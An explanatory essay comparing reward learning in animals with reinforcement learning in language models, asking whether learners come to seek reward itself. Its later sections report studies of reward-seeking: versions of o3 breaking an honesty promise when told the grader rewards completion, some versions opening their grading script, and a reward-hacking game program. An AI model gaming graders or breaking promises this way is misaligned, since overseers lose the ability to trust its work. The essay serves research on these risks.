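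Suppose food has a learned value of 1, a lever has a learned value of 0, and pressing the lever produces a reward signal of 5. A planner that ranks outcomes by predicted reward will press the lever once it learns what the lever does. A planner that ranks outcomes by its current learned values will choose food. But if the second planner presses the lever once by accident, the prediction error is 5. With a learning rate of 0.25, the lever's value rises to 1.25, so this planner now prefers the lever too. The two planners differ only until that first press, unless the second one foresees the change and avoids the lever. Someone who refuses to try cocaine because of what it might do to them is acting like the second planner.

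Turner also answers the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

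Critics reply that this argument leaves out planning. Turner limited the claim to algorithms that reinforce actions directly, without planning with a model of the world. People plan their important decisions, and highly capable AI systems probably will too. A planner that chooses the action with the highest predicted sum of future rewards aims at reward by design. On this view, people also aim at reward but estimate it badly. Someone who imagines connecting to Nozick's machine also pictures their family's grief, and that image triggers a prediction negative enough to outweigh the promised bliss.

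This reply can explain the refusals, but it could explain nearly any choice by adding another imagined consequence. Turner's position has difficulties too, since Turner accepts that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. People seem to care to some extent about their own experiences, as well as about things in the world.

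Even this preference is not quite for the reward signal, because dopamine can drive a person to pursue something without feeling pleasure. A person who plans to feel pleasure is therefore not planning to raise their dopamine. The third premise is true only of a learner that scores its plans by predicted reward, and the brain may score them in some other way.

### Wanting the flavour, not the signal

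Animals learn to prefer the flavours of nutritious foods, even though the nutrients reach the gut only after the animal tastes the food. According to The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026), a team including Zachary Knight found a pathway that links a food's flavour to its nutrients. In the minute after eating, once gut signals reach the brain, specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left basolateral amygdala, outside the areas where researchers usually study dopamine.

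Medical Insider's *Почему мы постепенно начинаем любить горький кофе* (2026) reports that mice lacking this signal ate as usual but did not come to prefer the new flavour. The signal was therefore needed for learning what to want later, but not for eating. Two small studies found similar activity in people.

A mouse that has learned this way seeks the flavour, which it can detect before it eats. It doesn't need to represent the nutrients in its gut or the dopamine in its amygdala. This is how Turner expects reward to work, though it doesn't show that an animal with a richer model of the world would seek only the flavour.

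### Songbirds and a learned standard

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, often its father, and then practises for about two months until it can produce a copy. It gets no food or juice for singing well. Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) tested whether dopamine neurons nevertheless signal errors in the song.

Researchers recorded from VTA neurons that project to Area X, the part of a songbird's basal ganglia devoted to song. While a bird sang, they distorted one syllable on half of its repetitions by playing a 50-millisecond piece of another syllable over it. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one, although nothing about the undistorted syllable had changed.

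A prediction error explains both responses. Suppose an undistorted syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0. If half are distorted, the bird should expect 0.5, so an undistorted syllable gives an error of +0.5 and a distorted one an error of −0.5. If only 20 percent are distorted, the bird should expect 0.8, and an undistorted syllable gives an error of +0.2. When the team distorted a second syllable 20 percent of the time, the neurons did respond less to its undistorted version.

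In 2022 Duffy and colleagues recorded during undistorted song to test whether the birds were judging their own singing or had only learned when to expect an outside noise. Gadagkar concludes that the neurons also evaluate natural variations in performance. To test whether the signal causes learning, Hisey and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues (both 2018) stimulated the dopamine axons in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a chosen pitch. The birds moved the syllable towards that pitch, or away from it when the experimenters reduced the axons' activity instead. Blocking D1 receptors prevented these changes.

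Song learning in birds suggests that primary reward can depend on something the learner has memorised, not only on a fixed list of outcomes such as food and warmth. Evolution may have supplied the tendency to copy a tutor, but each bird has to learn which song counts as success.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two parts. Innate rewards come from the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains circuits that the genome specifies. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful as the Steering Subsystem sends it rewards and other training signals. A squirrel and a person could therefore have similar learning algorithms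 but want different things, because their brainstems reward different things.

Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals. No gene could specify a wish to get out of debt, because the steering part has no concept of debt. Such a wish has to develop from innate drives and everything the person has learned. In this account, predictors in the learning part link each thought to bodily outcomes, such as an imminent salty taste. The steering part evaluates the thought using those predictions and the body's present needs. This would explain why rats short of sodium approached a lever that had only ever delivered a disgusting taste. The lever's stored value was negative, but the steering part could override it as soon as the rats expected salt.

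Some of this account rests on good evidence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for hunger, pain and escape, and human newborns pay special attention to faces. Each of the two parts of the brain has its own processing for vision and taste, which makes sense if an innate reaction needs a detector that the genome can wire in advance. The claim that nearly all the rest of the brain learns from scratch is much less certain. In 1974 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found that the visual cortex of monkeys with no visual experience already had an orderly arrangement of cells that respond to lines at different angles. The cortex might have learned this arrangement from spontaneous activity before birth, but its outputs were not random when the monkeys first opened their eyes.

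The proposal about how thoughts receive their scores is mostly conjecture. Byrnes presents it as a personal view, not the consensus among neuroscientists, and nobody has recorded the whole loop from a thought to its innate evaluation. The idea that guilt, loyalty and love depend on particular innate circuits is also mostly conjecture, and researchers have yet to identify most of these circuits.

If Byrnes is right, the third premise needs changing. People would plan for an outcome if imagining it produced a good reaction in the steering part. The thought of endless stimulation might appeal to some people and horrify others, depending on what else it brought to mind.

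### Language models and their graders

Researchers can run a more direct test on AI systems, because they can save copies of a learner during training and change what each copy believes. Language models also make the second premise more plausible. They learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have a concept of graders. Turner has since acknowledged that reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

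*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would earn reward and acts on that. A program that steered a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat only because a grader would catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

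In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell such a model from one that shares its developers' aims. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

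| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early one on trivial matters of coding style. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other, the results changed little over training. The method also gave the right answer for models that the team had deliberately trained to please a particular authority.

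These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about what earns reward, but they don't show what motivates the model. Højmark and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. Their conclusions also apply only to the kinds of task they tested.

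The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking therefore seems too broad, though Olmo 3 may have had less reinforcement learning, or less varied tasks, than o3.

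Variety could matter because a thought about reward is useful in every task, while a thought about rubbish is useful in only one. The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how this might work. Suppose a learner trains equally on several tasks, each worth a reward of 1. Each task has its own cue, and a general cue, "this will earn reward", is present in every task. Each error raises the weights of the general cue and one task cue by the same amount, so the general cue's weight equals the sum of the task cues' weights. With one task, both weights end at 0.5, but with nine tasks, the general cue's weight ends at 0.9 and each task cue's at 0.1.

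*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a different toy model, in which reward-seeking thoughts can dominate after training even when they are very rare at first, if the tasks are varied enough. In both the calculation and the toy model, the learner must have some thoughts about reward at first, because training can't strengthen a thought that never occurs. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues provide a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They intend these measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

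The first premise has had a more direct test. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the change in a trait's average level:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness + change during transmission

Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader. If training gives these answers a weight of 1.2 and the others a weight of 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the average fitness is 1. The share that mention the grader therefore rises from 50 to 60 percent, whether or not mentioning the grader helped to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to features inside a language model during 20 steps of training on maths problems. Features changed in the direction of their initial correlation with reward, though the size of the change varied. This fits the premise, but almost any trait that accompanies reward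 could grow.

Some models also represent how well they are doing. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) found that fewer than 1 percent of the units in a layer could predict whether the model would answer correctly. Switching off the top 1 percent of these "value neurons" in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers tested. Switching off random units had little effect. In one layer where the team compared different kinds of task, switching off value neurons changed recall of facts little. Xu and colleagues call these tests preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually large activity.

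They also found "dopamine neurons" whose activity tracks how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next. The evidence doesn't fully support the name, because dopamine changes synapses, while these units have no known role in changing the model's weights. A model can also track its chance of success without wanting a high score, much as a chess player can judge a position without caring about ratings.

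### How far the comparison goes

Animals keep learning throughout their lives. A rat that presses a lever that delivers a reward will want to press it more the next time, so a single discovery can change how it behaves from then on. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its developers release it, so finding a way to raise its score would not reinforce the behavior. Any tendency to seek approval that it acquired in training would also remain, because no later prediction errors would correct it.

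Brains also learn from many signals. Dopamine in the ventral striatum strengthens the pursuit of rewards, while dopamine in the tail of the striatum can promote avoidance or strengthen a habit without reward. A model's graded answer typically gets one score, and that score applies to everything the model did to reach it. Thoughts about the grader therefore have more opportunity to be reinforced than thoughts about dopamine would have in an animal whose signals differ between brain regions.

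The largest difference may be between an innate drive and a grader. A sodium-deprived rat loses interest in salt once it has had enough, but there is no natural point at which a score is high enough. A model can also read about its grader and sometimes find it, as some versions of o3 did when they searched for the grading script and opened it. If Byrnes is right that the brain's rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, the thought of cheating could feel bad and lose its appeal before the person acts. A grader that scores only the final answer can't discourage that thought unless the thought affects the answer.
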